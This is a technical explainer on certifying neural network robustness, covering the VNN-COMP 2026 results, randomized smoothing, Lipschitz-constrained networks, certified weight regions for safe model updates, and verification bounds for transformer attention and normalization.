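These conditions force y = z when s = 1 and y = 0 when s = 0. If we let s take any value between 0 and 1, they allow exactly the region under CROWN's upper line, so the solver can start from that relaxation and then branch on the switches. Tighter values of l and u shrink this region and remove the need for a switch at some units.

The worst case remains hard because a ReLU network can encode 3-SAT, the problem of making every clause in a list true, where each clause has a form like "a or b or not c". When a, b and c are each 0 or 1, the unit ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c)) outputs 1 if this clause is false and 0 if it is true. The network's first output can be 1 minus the sum of all such units, so it equals 1 only if every clause is true. A second output can sum x − ReLU(2x − 1) over all the variables. Each term is 0 at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive in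 between, so requiring the sum to be 0 rules out fractional values.

An input that meets both conditions is a solution to the puzzle, so a verifier that quickly settled every such network would also quickly solve 3-SAT, which is NP-complete. A counterexample is easy to check once found, so the verification problem is NP-complete too.

### What the 2026 competition measured

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) compares thirteen tools on rented machines of equal cost. The tests include 100 networks built from 3-SAT puzzles with up to 100 variables. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved all 100, although the general problem is NP-complete.

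α,β-CROWN combines optimised linear bounds with branch and bound, and adds mixed-integer programming for smaller networks. The β refers to extra variables that carry the result of each split into the linear bounds, so that the tool can process many cases at once on a graphics processor without calling a linear-programming solver for each.

In the main track, the winner solved 3,164 of 3,373 instances (94%), proving the property in 1,982 and finding counterexamples in 1,182. One benchmark with very small networks supplied 1,080 of these instances, and without it the winner solved 91%. Time limits averaged about 140 seconds per instance. The table shows the winner's results on six benchmarks.

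| Network | Weights | Time limit | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 20 s | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 100 s | 139 | 38 | 23 |
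| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 20 min on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Verifiers have become much faster on the aircraft benchmark. Its properties come from the Reluplex paper, in which some took days to check and others never finished. Three tools now solve all 186 within about two minutes each.

The difficulty of verifying a network depends on more than its size. VGG16 has 138 million weights, but some of its instances change only a single pixel, which probably leaves few units unstable. More than a third of the transformer instances remained unresolved, although the transformers have fewer than 80,000 weights. Besides ReLU, they contain attention layers, whose multiplications and softmax are harder to enclose between straight lines.

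These shares don't measure how often a verifier would succeed on an ordinary network. Training for the CIFAR-100 networks used CROWN, which makes networks easier to verify. The benchmark then left out the images that plain CROWN could certify, which makes the remaining instances harder. On another benchmark, which mixes networks trained in the standard way with networks trained for verification, α,β-CROWN refuted 127 of 180 properties and proved only 25. Tighter bounds couldn't prove the refuted properties, because the network does change its answer in those cases.

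SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, searches for counterexamples and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN without splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples, not far behind the winner, but only 544 proofs, compared with the winner's 1,982. The more compute-intensive methods therefore mainly add proofs, which are what a safety gate needs.

A program that implements a sound method can still give wrong results. The organisers recorded wrong results, including invalid counterexamples, from eight of the thirteen tools. α,β-CROWN had one wrong result, on a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none and solved 3,108 instances, although its developers built it in about two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool.

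The scoring can miss an error when nobody knows the right answer. ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances, though it had ten wrong results elsewhere. The benchmark's designers had excluded images with known adversarial examples, so a tool that always answered "proved" would probably have lost no points. ACT may use a better method, but its score doesn't establish that.

The number of benchmarks in VNN-COMP, the neural network verification competition, is growing, so the shares of instances solved in different years are hard to compare. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 8 teams and 16 benchmarks in the regular track. In 2026 that track had 24 benchmarks.

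### Averaging over noise

The verifiers described so far must analyse the network's layers, but randomized smoothing uses only the network's outputs, so it works for a classifier of any size or design. It makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, runs the classifier on every noisy copy, and returns the most frequent label. The noise for each input value is drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

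Suppose that the classifier answers "cat" on a share p of all possible noisy copies, with p above one half. Then no change to the input shorter than

R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the smoothed label, where distance is Euclidean and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the bell-curve function used earlier.

If an attacker moves the input by a distance r, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves by r too. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the share of copies classified as "cat" falls furthest when the classifier outputs "cat" on one side of a flat boundary and the attacker moves straight towards the other side. In that case the share drops from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which stays above one half as long as r is less than σ·Φ⁻¹(p).

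This is also a Lipschitz certificate. The quantity Φ⁻¹(p) is positive as long as "cat" has a majority, and the noise limits its rate of change to 1/σ, however steep the original network is. The radius is again a margin divided by L, where the margin is Φ⁻¹(p) and L is 1/σ.

With σ = 0.5 and p = 99%, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. We can't compute p exactly, so we estimate it from samples and use a lower confidence limit. If all n noisy copies give "cat", we can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.001^(1/n), by the same reasoning as for a gate's clean test record. With 1,000 samples, the limit is 99.3% and the radius is 1.23, and with 100,000 samples, they are 99.993% and 1.91. A hundred times as much computing therefore increases the largest possible radius by about half.

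In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) make two objections to smoothing. Certifying one image takes thousands to tens of thousands of runs of the network, so most researchers test on at most 1,000 images. A certificate also has a chance, usually below 0.1%, of being wrong, which Hu and colleagues consider unacceptable where security is critical.

The first objection is the stronger one. If all samples agree, cutting the risk from 0.1% to one in a million at the same radius takes only twice as many samples. But the risk never reaches zero, so smoothing is not strictly sound. To reduce computation, *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) uses a linear approximation of the network to calculate how noise affects its output, and reports certification almost ten times as fast.

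Smoothing also has trouble with ordinary networks, because they don't recognise noisy images. The same paper lists results for an earlier smoothing method on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. The method measures perturbations by the sum of the changes to all input values. At a radius of 0.5, certified accuracy was 69.8% for a network trained on noisy images and 10.2% for one trained normally, compared with 10% for guessing.

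Developers can instead put a denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier. Carlini and colleagues did this with a diffusion model in 2022 and reported a certified accuracy of 71% on ImageNet, a much harder set with 1,000 classes, at a Euclidean radius of 0.5. In either case, the certificate belongs to the label that wins the vote, so the deployed system has to add noise and vote as well. (For text, developers need another kind of randomness, such as deleting words.)

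### Networks built to have a constant of 1

A developer who can train a new network can choose layers that keep the simple product small. In a 1-Lipschitz network, no layer increases any distance, so the product is at most 1. As Brau and colleagues point out, certifying an input then takes a single run of the network. The program divides the resulting margin by √2.

The usual building block is an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length. This keeps the bound at 1 without reducing the margins, whereas a matrix that shrinks most directions would also satisfy L ≤ 1 but would reduce the margins.

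ReLU is poorly suited to tight Lipschitz bounds because it sets negative values to zero, which erases the distances between them. Hu and colleagues instead take the absolute value of some of the numbers, three quarters by default, and leave the rest unchanged. The absolute value has a Lipschitz constant of 1 when treated as a single operation. If two ReLU units and two weight matrices compute the same function, multiplying the layers' constants gives a bound of 2. Part of the looseness in the first example therefore comes from how the network represents the function.

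Keeping a matrix orthogonal during training is difficult because an ordinary training step breaks this property. Earlier designs recomputed an orthogonal matrix from unconstrained numbers at every step, which is slow for large networks. Hu and colleagues instead train their network, LipNeXt, by multiplying each matrix by a small rotation. Computing the rotation exactly requires a matrix exponential, but the first few terms of its series are accurate enough for small steps. After each pass through the data, they replace each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one to remove the accumulated error.

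Image networks must also combine information from neighbouring pixels, usually with filters that take weighted sums. Hu and colleagues prove that if such a filter acts on one channel and preserves all distances, it can have only one nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1, so it can only shift the image and perhaps flip its sign. LipNeXt shifts some channels by one pixel in each direction and uses the orthogonal matrices to mix the channels. It leaves out attention, which has no simple Lipschitz bound.

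LipNeXt has the best known deterministic results on these two test sets at the smallest standard radius, a Euclidean distance of 36/255 with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. For comparison, the original vision transformer of 2020, which has no certificate, labelled 99.5% of CIFAR-10 and 88.6% of ImageNet correctly after training on about 300 million other images.

| Test set | Certified radius | LipNeXt, clean accuracy | LipNeXt, certified accuracy | Clean accuracy lost against the 2020 transformer |
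|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% | 6.8 points |
| ImageNet | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% | 31.6 points |
| ImageNet | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% | 47.6 points |

Some of this loss is due to the transformer's extra training data. A standard ResNet-50, an older design trained only on ImageNet, reaches about 76%, which is still 19 points above the best LipNeXt model. The CIFAR-10 model was also trained on images generated by a diffusion model. A version half its size, trained without them, reached 85.0% clean and 73.2% certified accuracy.

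The two ImageNet rows describe different models, because training for a larger radius lowers accuracy. The same trade-off appears on CIFAR-10. At a radius of 108/255, an older design called AOL certifies 49.0% without artificial data, compared with 43.3% for the larger LipNeXt, but AOL's clean accuracy is only 71.6%.

The certified changes are small. A radius of 36/255 allows an attacker to change one colour value by 36 of its 255 brightness levels. An attacker who spreads the change evenly over all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image can move each by only 0.65 levels. An ImageNet image at the usual resolution has 150,528 values, so even a radius of 1 allows a uniform change of only about two thirds of a level.

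Certifying a network against changes to every pixel at once is therefore a separate goal. For this, developers mostly train with interval bounds and then verify with branch and bound. Ladner and colleagues list results for six such networks. In the best CIFAR-10 result, which allows every pixel value to change by up to 2 levels, clean accuracy is 83.5% and certified accuracy is 66.0%. When the limit is 8 levels, these fall to 57.2% and 35.5%.

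Even with this training, α,β-CROWN timed out on 2,994 of 60,000 images, although it had up to 1,000 seconds for each. The wider of the two networks for 2 levels had a certified accuracy of only 60.3%, but 14.3% of its images timed out, compared with 6.6% for the narrower one. If most of the wider network's timed-out images are safe, it may be more robust than the narrower one.

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) ranks smoothing and Lipschitz networks as the leading methods for Euclidean distance. On ImageNet, smoothing is well ahead. It certified 71% in 2022, at more than three times the radius at which LipNeXt certifies 41.2%. However, LipNeXt needs only one run per image, and its certificates have no sampling error.

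Hu and colleagues found that certified accuracy rises slowly as models grow. On 400 of the ImageNet classes, making the network four times as wide, with about sixteen times as many weights, raised certified accuracy at a radius of 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Doubling the depth from 64 to 128 layers at a fixed width brought no improvement. On the full ImageNet dataset at a radius of 36/255, their two-billion-weight model is only half a percentage point ahead of BRONet, an earlier design with 86 million weights that was trained with artificial images.

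## How much useful change fits inside a certified region of weights

A gate with one fixed ball can accept changes forever while the model barely moves, because every accepted set of weights lies within r of the checked centre θ₀, where the model started. This gate still meets Scrivens's condition of unbounded utility, which is based on the number of accepted changes.

The Lipschitz constant L also limits how much the model can improve inside the ball. Suppose safety means keeping a reward above a floor, and the current reward is m above it. The certified radius is then r = m/L. L bounds changes in both directions, so the reward can't fall or rise by more than m anywhere in the ball. If we measure performance by another quantity with Lipschitz constant L_J, that quantity can rise by at most L_J·r, or (L_J/L)·m.

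Scrivens tested how far the point robot could improve within a single ball, using changes that followed an estimate of the gradient, the direction in weight space in which performance rises fastest. The gate accepted all 200 changes, and the score rose by about 3%, from 0.2287 to 0.2355. By then the controller was 0.0383 from the centre, which is 95% of this ball's radius and the furthest his procedure allowed, so it would have needed a new ball to improve much more.

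### The dimension penalty

A random change of scale σ has a length close to σ√d, because each of the d weights adds σ² on average to the squared length. For the change to have a reasonable chance of fitting inside the ball, we need

σ√d ≤ r, or σ ≤ r/√d

For the point robot, with r = 0.0073 and d = 240, √d is about 15.5 and the limit on σ is about 0.0005. In the Qwen experiment, with r = 0.011 and 1.26 million trainable weights, √d is about 1,120 and the limit is about 0.00001. With that many weights, increasing σ by 0.3% lowers the acceptance rate from 99% to 1%.

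A gradient step inside the ball is also small for each weight, since its root-mean-square change per weight is its length divided by √d. But it has much more effect than a random step of the same length. Suppose the margin m is a linear function of the weights and falls by L per unit of length in the steepest direction. A step of length r = m/L in that direction uses up the whole margin. A random step of the same length typically changes the margin by only m/√d, which is about 6% of it for 240 weights and 0.09% for 1.26 million. Because the ball has to allow for the worst direction, it excludes many random changes that are almost certainly safe.

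### Why sampling underestimates the constant

The same geometry makes random sampling a poor way to find L. In the linear example, the slope in a random direction is typically about L/√d. With 240 weights, the steepest of 300 random directions would have a slope of about a fifth of L. Multiplying by Scrivens's safety factor of 2.5 gives half of L, so the ball would be twice as wide as it should be. With 17,408 weights and about 200 samples, it would be about 18 times too wide.

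Random tests of the finished ball are unlikely to expose the mistake. If a ball for 240 weights were four times too wide, 200 random changes drawn from its edge would still all be safe about 99% of the time. The real errors may be smaller, because a robot's path is not a linear function of its weights and taking the worst case over many start and target pairs raises the sampled slopes. Even so, passing every random test is weak evidence that L is large enough.

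Scrivens built balls for controllers of seven sizes, using both a sampled constant and one he derived analytically. The last two columns below show each radius divided by √d.

| Weights | Estimated L | Analytical L | Estimated radius | Analytical radius | σ for estimated ball | σ for analytical ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84 | 7.64 | 53.6 | 0.0629 | 0.0090 | 0.0069 | 0.00098 |
| 240 | 11.16 | 141.1 | 0.0262 | 0.0021 | 0.0017 | 0.00013 |
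| 768 | 9.32 | 560.3 | 0.0511 | 0.00085 | 0.0019 | 0.000031 |
| 2,688 | 9.12 | 1,849 | 0.0346 | 0.00017 | 0.00067 | 0.0000033 |
| 5,760 | 7.19 | 2,223 | 0.0529 | 0.00017 | 0.00070 | 0.0000023 |
| 9,984 | 6.04 | 4,221 | 0.0562 | 0.00008 | 0.00056 | 0.0000008 |
| 17,408 | 8.50 | 6,533 | 0.0238 | 0.00003 | 0.00018 | 0.0000002 |

The estimated constant does not trend upward, while the analytical one grows more than a hundredfold. Some of this gap probably arises because the analysis is loose, but sampling would also underestimate the true slope by more as d grows.

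From these results, Scrivens reports that the usable σ falls as d^−0.54, only slightly faster than it would from the √d penalty alone. But he calculated it from the estimated radius. With the analytical radius, the usable σ falls roughly as d^−1.5, so doubling the number of weights cuts it by a factor of almost three. His claim of "unconditional" safety up to 17,408 weights depends on the analytical constants, so it applies only to the much smaller balls those constants give.

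### Whether the analytical constant covers the whole ball

The analytical constants in the table are what Scrivens calls "trajectory-specific". To compute one, he follows the path that the checked controller produces and solves an equation for how sensitive the path is to each weight j:

dSⱼ/dt = A(t)·Sⱼ + eⱼ(t)

Sⱼ is the shift in the system's state per unit of change in weight j. A(t) describes how an existing shift grows or shrinks at time t, and eⱼ(t) is the new shift that the changed weight adds at that moment.

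Solving this along one path gives the slope at θ₀. The soundness proof needs a constant that holds for every set of weights in the ball, and the slope may be steeper away from the centre. For example, let the margin be 1 − θ − θ² for a single weight θ. At θ = 0 the margin is 1 and falls at a rate of 1, which suggests a ball of radius 1, but the margin reaches zero at about θ = 0.62.

A valid proof also has to bound how fast the slope changes. In the example, the slope changes by 2 per unit of θ, so the margin at a distance ρ is at least 1 − ρ − ρ², which proves safety up to a distance of about 0.62. For the robot, we could instead bound A(t) and eⱼ(t) over all the weights in the ball and all the paths they produce. Scrivens's brief derivation does neither, so it doesn't justify the word "unconditional". The balls may still be safe, since the slope is unlikely to change much within a radius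 of 0.00003.

He also derives a constant from Grönwall's inequality, a standard limit on how fast two solutions of a differential equation can separate. For a controller with 240 weights, the constant is 3,227, compared with 112 for the trajectory-specific method. With a margin of about 0.3, the radius would be about 0.0001. However, his formula bounds the controller's output, and the safety proof requires a bound on the robot's position. The formula also leaves out how the robot's position affects the controller's next input.

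His results for simpler feedforward controllers raise another doubt, because he gives the same analytical constant, 45.7, for four networks that range from 130 to 4,610 weights. We would expect a bound computed from each network's weights to differ between networks.

### Ball chaining

To move further than r, a system needs a new centre. Scrivens's procedure, called ball chaining, repeats these steps:

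1. Run the oracle on the current controller and measure its margin.
2. Estimate L around it and set the radius to the margin divided by 2.5 times that estimate.
3. Propose a series of gradient-guided changes and accept those inside the ball.
4. Take the best accepted controller as the next centre, provided the oracle confirms that it is safe.

Chaining saves oracle calls only if the system takes many steps inside each ball. At σ = 0.01, the scale at which Scrivens tested the classifiers, a typical change to the point robot's controller has length 0.155. Covering that distance takes at least 22 balls of radius 0.0073, or about 75 of radius 0.0021, and each ball needs an oracle call, whereas the oracle could check the final controller in one call. The procedure also estimates a gradient at every step by running slightly altered controllers, so these experiments still needed many simulations.

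On Reacher, the simulated two-jointed arm, ten balls raised the average reward by 4.31 over five runs. The controller's final distance from its starting point was about 17 times the radius of the first ball. In the run Scrivens shows in detail, the margin grew from 2.88 to 5.61 and the radius from 0.074 to 0.780. Raising the reward moved the controller away from the safety limit by definition, because Scrivens had defined a safe arm as one whose mean reward is at least −20. He nonetheless calls the growth remarkable and concludes that improvement makes the system safer.

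The point robot has to avoid obstacles, so its performance and safety can conflict. Using ten balls raised its score by about 10%, but the margin fell from 0.357 to 0.050 in the reported run, and the controller's weights moved only 3.5 times the first ball's radius on average.

In Scrivens's version with two circular obstacles in the arm's workspace, reward still rose by 3.21 on average, but most of the progress came early. These figures are from one of the five runs:

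| Ball | Average reward | Margin | Radius | Distance from start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | −11.8 | 0.046 | 0.084 | 0.080 |
| 3rd | −10.8 | 0.041 | 0.058 | 0.132 |
| 5th | −9.9 | 0.016 | 0.118 | 0.290 |
| 7th | −9.8 | 0.005 | 0.029 | 0.311 |
| 10th | −9.8 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.319 |

The first five balls moved the controller by 0.290, and the last five moved it by another 0.029. The best controllers bring the arm closer to an obstacle, so the margin shrinks as the controller approaches them, and the ball's radius tends to shrink too. The ball limits changes to the weights equally in every direction, including directions that would move the arm away from the obstacle.

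In this experiment, one run also had 6 false acceptances in 400 checks. Scrivens says the other four runs had none, but he gives a mean of 1.4 and a standard deviation of 2.6. Those figures fit runs with 6, 1, 0, 0 and 0 false acceptances, so a second run may have had one.

Even one such error means the estimate of L was too low, despite the safety factor. The point robot's results suggest how this can happen. Dividing each margin by its radius gives the constant the gate used, which was about 6 for the fifth ball and 22 for the sixth, although their centres were less than 0.022 apart. Either the slope changes quickly over short distances or the sampling is very noisy, and a safety factor of 2.5 is too small to cover a jump of this size.

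Rechecking at the next centre doesn't fully solve the problem, because the oracle checks only the controller chosen as the new centre. A system that ran each accepted version immediately could already have used an unsafe one.

### Separate balls for groups of weights

Some weights affect behaviour much less than others, so one radius for all of them is wasteful. Scrivens estimates a separate constant L_k for each group of weights, such as one layer's biases. If Δθ_k is the change to group k, the whole change is safe when

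Σ L_k·‖Δθ_k‖ < m

If only one group of weights changes, its radius is m/L_k. In the 240-weight controller, the 12 time constants, which set how quickly each unit responds, have a radius of 0.987, 37 times the radius for the full network. In a controller with 2,688 weights, the time constants' radius is 9 times the full-network radius. In two feedforward networks, the group with the largest radius has 3.4 times the full-network radius in one and 4.3 times in the other.

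The time constants have a radius 37 times as large because changing them barely affects the robot's path. Whichever group of weights we change, the certificate limits the shift in the path to less than m, so the larger radius doesn't allow 37 times as much change in behaviour. It is useful if the task depends on the time constants in a way that the safety measure does not.

Combining the group constants also loses some precision. For the 240-weight controller, they combine to 33.7, while the direct estimate for the full network is 14.4. If every group may change in any direction, the combined constant therefore gives a ball less than half as wide as the direct estimate does.

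### Bounding each weight separately

Other methods limit how much each weight can change instead of limiting the total length of the change, so the certified region is a box. In *Towards Certificated Model Robustness Against Weight Perturbations* (2020), Weng, Zhao and colleagues look for the largest ε such that a classifier keeps its label on a given input when every weight moves by up to ε.

If each weight in w can change by at most ε, the output of a unit that computes w·x can change by at most ε times the sum of the absolute values in x. For x = (1, −2, 3) and ε = 0.1, the limit is 0.6. To carry this limit through the later layers, the method encloses each ReLU between two straight lines, as CROWN does for changes to the input. It then uses a binary search to find the largest ε for which the correct class still wins.

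The calculation is harder when several layers change at once, because the changes multiply. If two successive weights become w₁ + e₁ and w₂ + e₂, their product contains the extra term e₁e₂. For these cases, Weng and colleagues combine their linear bounds with looser interval bounds.

The paper's main analysis covers fully connected ReLU networks and is applied to quantization, which stores weights with fewer bits. Rounding to values spaced q apart moves a weight by at most q/2. If the certified radius is ε, a spacing of up to 2ε therefore can't change the label on the certified input, as long as every weight lies within the available range. The paper reports that using the certified radii as limits during quantization gives better accuracy than methods that ignore the effect of changing the weights. A small region has a modest use here because quantization is meant to preserve the network's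 behaviour, unlike self-improvement, which has to change it.

A box with the same width for every weight doesn't avoid the dimension penalty. If the margin depends equally on all d weights, the worst corner of the box is ε√d from the center, so ε can't exceed r/√d. A box is more useful when its width varies from weight to weight.

Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, search for such boxes in which the model keeps a minimum accuracy on a task it has already learned. They use interval arithmetic for the weights as well as the units, so a weight between 0.9 and 1.1 times a value between 2 and 3 gives a result between 1.8 and 3.3. For each test example, they calculate the lowest possible score for the correct class and the highest possible score for every other class. If the correct class's lowest score is higher than all the others' highest scores,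 every network in the box labels that example correctly.

The search alternates between widening the box and increasing a penalty for breaking the accuracy limit. A final calculation then checks the box. After that, developers can train on new data with any method, moving any weight that leaves its interval back to the nearest permitted value. This trims a large proposed change to fit the box, whereas Scrivens's gate would reject it.

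On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they trained a network with two small convolutional layers and one dense layer on one pair of digits after another. Their method was competitive with standard ways of preventing forgetting and also guaranteed a minimum accuracy. Learning two pairs took 43 seconds, including 13 seconds to compute the box, compared with 16 seconds for ordinary training.

The box kept growing during the search, but the boxes that gave the best accuracy on the next task appeared early on. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues suggest that the search enlarges the box by widening the intervals of weights that hardly affect the output, while the weights needed for the next task stay almost fixed. Likewise, the large radius for the robot's time constants does not show that much useful change fits inside it.

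They therefore save several boxes during the search and choose among them later. They also used a few examples of the next task to identify the weights that mattered for it. In the hardest version of the digit test, an ordinary box allowed only 20% accuracy on the second task. When they froze the 82.5% of weights that mattered least for that task and searched for a box over the rest, accuracy rose to 73%, though it varied widely between runs. Without examples of the next task, the best result was 39%. So the size of a certified region is a poor measure of its value unless we also know which changes the model will need.

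The model must stay inside the boxes for all earlier tasks, so the permitted region can only shrink with each new task. If developers keep some old examples, they can instead compute a new box around the current weights, much as ball chaining does.

Interval bounds prove accuracy on the test examples, but the guarantee is meant to cover all examples from the same source. With 1,000 test examples, we have to subtract about 3.9 percentage points to be 95% confident, so a proven accuracy of 90% becomes about 86%. This calculation is valid only if the test examples played no part in choosing the box.

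Interval bounds get looser with depth, and uncertainty in the early layers affects every later layer. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues warn that the early layers of a deep network may be effectively frozen. In their tests with ResNet18, an image network, they changed only the final classifier. For language models, they trained a linear layer on the models' frozen text embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each text. They obtained useful accuracy guarantees for hate-speech detection and sentiment analysis, but the certified changes were limited to the linear layer and did not include the language models' own weights.

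### Reusing a proof after an update

Developers can also verify the updated network directly, using the earlier proof to save work. In *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, Cheng and Yan (2020) give several conditions under which an earlier proof makes full re-verification unnecessary, and report an initial laboratory experiment. One simple way to reuse a proof is to keep the sets that it showed contain each layer's outputs. If the updated layers still map each set into the next, the conclusion still holds. Cheng and Yan note that some shortcuts used by exact solvers become invalid when the range of permitted inputs grows, so a verifier can't reuse everything it computed before.

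*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare et al., 2023) reuses the tree of cases from an earlier branch-and-bound run. In the tent-shaped network described earlier, the proof succeeded after splitting on whether the first unit was on or off. If training then changes the weights slightly, the verifier can start with those two cases instead of finding the split again. It still computes new bounds for each case, so the result is a proof about the updated network. The old and new networks must have the same architecture. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) describes a later extension that also estimates how much further splitting each case needs.

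Proof reuse doesn't confine the new weights to a ball or box, so a developer can make a large change, and the verifier can accept it if it finds a proof for the new network. However, the old cases become less helpful as the networks diverge, and each update still needs a run of the verifier, which takes much longer than measuring a distance.

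## Why the bounds weaken in a transformer

Most of the certificates described so far apply to networks built from weight matrices and ReLU units. Transformers also use attention, which multiplies two input-dependent quantities, and normalization, which divides by one. These operations are harder to bound, and the looseness in their bounds multiplies from layer to layer.

GPT-2 and most later language models repeat one kind of block many times. The block normalizes each token's list of numbers, passes the results to several attention heads and adds their output to the original list. It then normalizes again, runs a small two-layer network on each token separately and adds that output too.

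For each token, an attention head computes three shorter lists, called the query, the key and the value. The score between two tokens is the dot product of one token's query and the other's key, divided by a fixed number. For each query, the softmax turns the scores s₁, …, sₙ into positive weights that add up to 1:

aⱼ = e^(sⱼ) / (e^(s₁) + … + e^(sₙ))

The head's output is the average of the values, using these weights.

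### A slope with no upper limit

Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih proved in 2021 that dot-product self-attention has no global Lipschitz constant. We can see why with three tokens that are single numbers: x, t and −t. Suppose that each token is its own query, key and value. The output for the first token is then

y = (x·e^(x²) + t·e^(xt) − t·e^(−xt)) / (e^(x²) + e^(xt) + e^(−xt))

At x = 0, the three weights are equal and y is 0. The slope there is (1 + 2t²)/3, which is 1 for t = 1, 67 for t = 10 and 6,667 for t = 100. The slope grows with the square of t because t affects the output through both the scores and the values. Since t can be any number, no constant bounds the slope for all inputs.

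Dot-product attention has a finite Lipschitz constant when its inputs are bounded. If every token lies between −R and R, the slope is at most a multiple of R² plus a constant. Kim and colleagues proposed a form of attention that has a global constant because it compares tokens by distance instead of dot product, but language models have generally kept the dot product.

### Normalization and depth

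Normalization supplies the limit that attention needs. It subtracts the mean from a token's d numbers and divides by their standard deviation:

LN(x) = γ·(x − mean) / √(variance + ε) + b

Here γ and b are learned, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With γ = 1 and b = 0, the norm of the result is at most √d. In GPT-2 small, d is 768, so this bound is about 28.

But normalization can also have a steep slope. When the numbers in a token's list are almost equal, their variance is close to zero, and normalization divides by little more than √ε. With ε = 0.00001, a common choice, this stretches differences by a factor of up to 1/√ε, or about 316. When the variance is 1, the factor is only about 1. A trained model may never produce a list near the worst case, but a global constant must be large enough to cover it. If a verifier can prove that the variance stays above 0.01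 near a particular input, it can use a factor of 10 there.

The layer constants then multiply. Each half of a block adds its output to its input, so if the output has constant L, the sum has constant at most 1 + L. If everything except normalization had a constant of 1, each half, including the added input, would have a bound of 317, and the whole block about 100,000. For the 12 blocks of GPT-2 small, the product is about 10⁶⁰. Even if each block at most doubled distances, a model with 28 blocks would have a bound of about 268 million.

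Verifiers for transformers therefore mostly work like CROWN and bound the network only near one input.

### Enclosing the product of a query and a key

Each score is a sum of products q·k in which both factors can vary. Shi and colleagues extended linear bounds to this case in 2020 by enclosing each product between two planes. For example, if q and k both lie between −1 and 1, then

q·k ≤ 1 + q − k

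This always holds because the difference between the two sides is (1 + q)(1 − k), which can't be negative. The bound is exact when q = −1 or k = 1, but at q = 1 and k = −1 the plane gives 3 while the product is −1. The mirror-image plane, 1 − q + k, is exact at that corner and too high by 4 at q = −1 and k = 1.

DeepT (Bonaert et al., 2021) uses zonotopes instead of pairs of planes. A zonotope represents each number as a fixed centre plus multiples of shared unknowns, so the verifier can track how the numbers vary together.

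Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, return to planes and use both of them. If P₁ and P₂ are the two upper planes, the smaller of them is the tighter bound at each point. It isn't a plane, but we can write it with a ReLU:

min(P₁, P₂) = P₁ − ReLU(P₁ − P₂)

Replacing the ReLU with CROWN's lower line, α·z, gives the plane (1 − α)·P₁ + α·P₂. This is P₁, the plane that Shi and colleagues used, when α = 0, and its mirror image, P₂, when α = 1. In the example, α = ½ gives the constant bound 1.

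The best α for a product depends on how the later layers use the score, so Liu and colleagues adjust all the α values by gradient steps until the proof succeeds or the search ends. α-CROWN adjusts the slopes of ordinary ReLU units in the same way.

The paper also tests a faster version that sets each α to 0 or 1 by comparing how far P₁ − P₂ can rise above zero with how far it can fall below. With the ranges computed as in the paper's formulas, both distances equal the width of q's interval times the width of k's, so the comparison would always end in a tie. The reported gains of the faster version, up to 1.8 times the earlier radius, must come from something the formulas leave out, such as tighter ranges in the code or the way it breaks ties.

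The tests used models that classify film and business reviews as positive or negative. The verifier let the list of numbers representing one word change by a total of up to ε and searched for the largest ε at which it could still prove the label. For models with one layer, the new method did about as well as the 2020 one. For models with six layers, the largest ε it found was up to 3.6 times as large. It also took about 85 times as long, averaging 973 seconds per film review compared with 11.

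Time also rises quickly with depth. Going from three layers to six raised the average time per film review from 102 seconds to 973. If each further doubling multiplied the time by the same factor, a model with 24 layers would take about a day per review.

These results are less useful for a language model for two reasons. The tested models use a simplified normalization that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, which removes the factor of up to 316. The certificate also covers a ball around the list of numbers that represents a word, and that ball may contain few real words. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest combining their verifier with methods that build regions around actual replacement words.

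### The exact range of a softmax average

Once the verifier has an interval for each score, it must bound the weighted average that the softmax produces. Earlier methods enclosed the softmax in simpler functions and then applied the values. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) shows that the exact minimum of this average is easy to compute if the values are fixed.

Take three tokens with values 0, 1 and 3, whose scores can each lie anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5. When we raise one score and leave the others alone, the average moves steadily towards that token's value. The minimum must therefore occur with every score at one end of its interval. Tokens with low values should have high scores, and tokens with high values should have low scores. The only question is where to draw the line between them, which leaves four candidates:

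| Tokens given the high score | Weighted average |
|---|---|
| None | 1.33 |
| Value 0 | 0.85 |
| Values 0 and 1 | 0.89 |
| All three | 1.33 |

The minimum is therefore 0.85. Bounding each weight separately instead shows that none can fall below 0.155, which gives a bound of only 0.62 on the average.

After sorting, n tokens give n + 1 candidates, so 49 tokens need 50 checks instead of 2⁴⁹. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi also prove that no sound method can do better given only the values and the score intervals.

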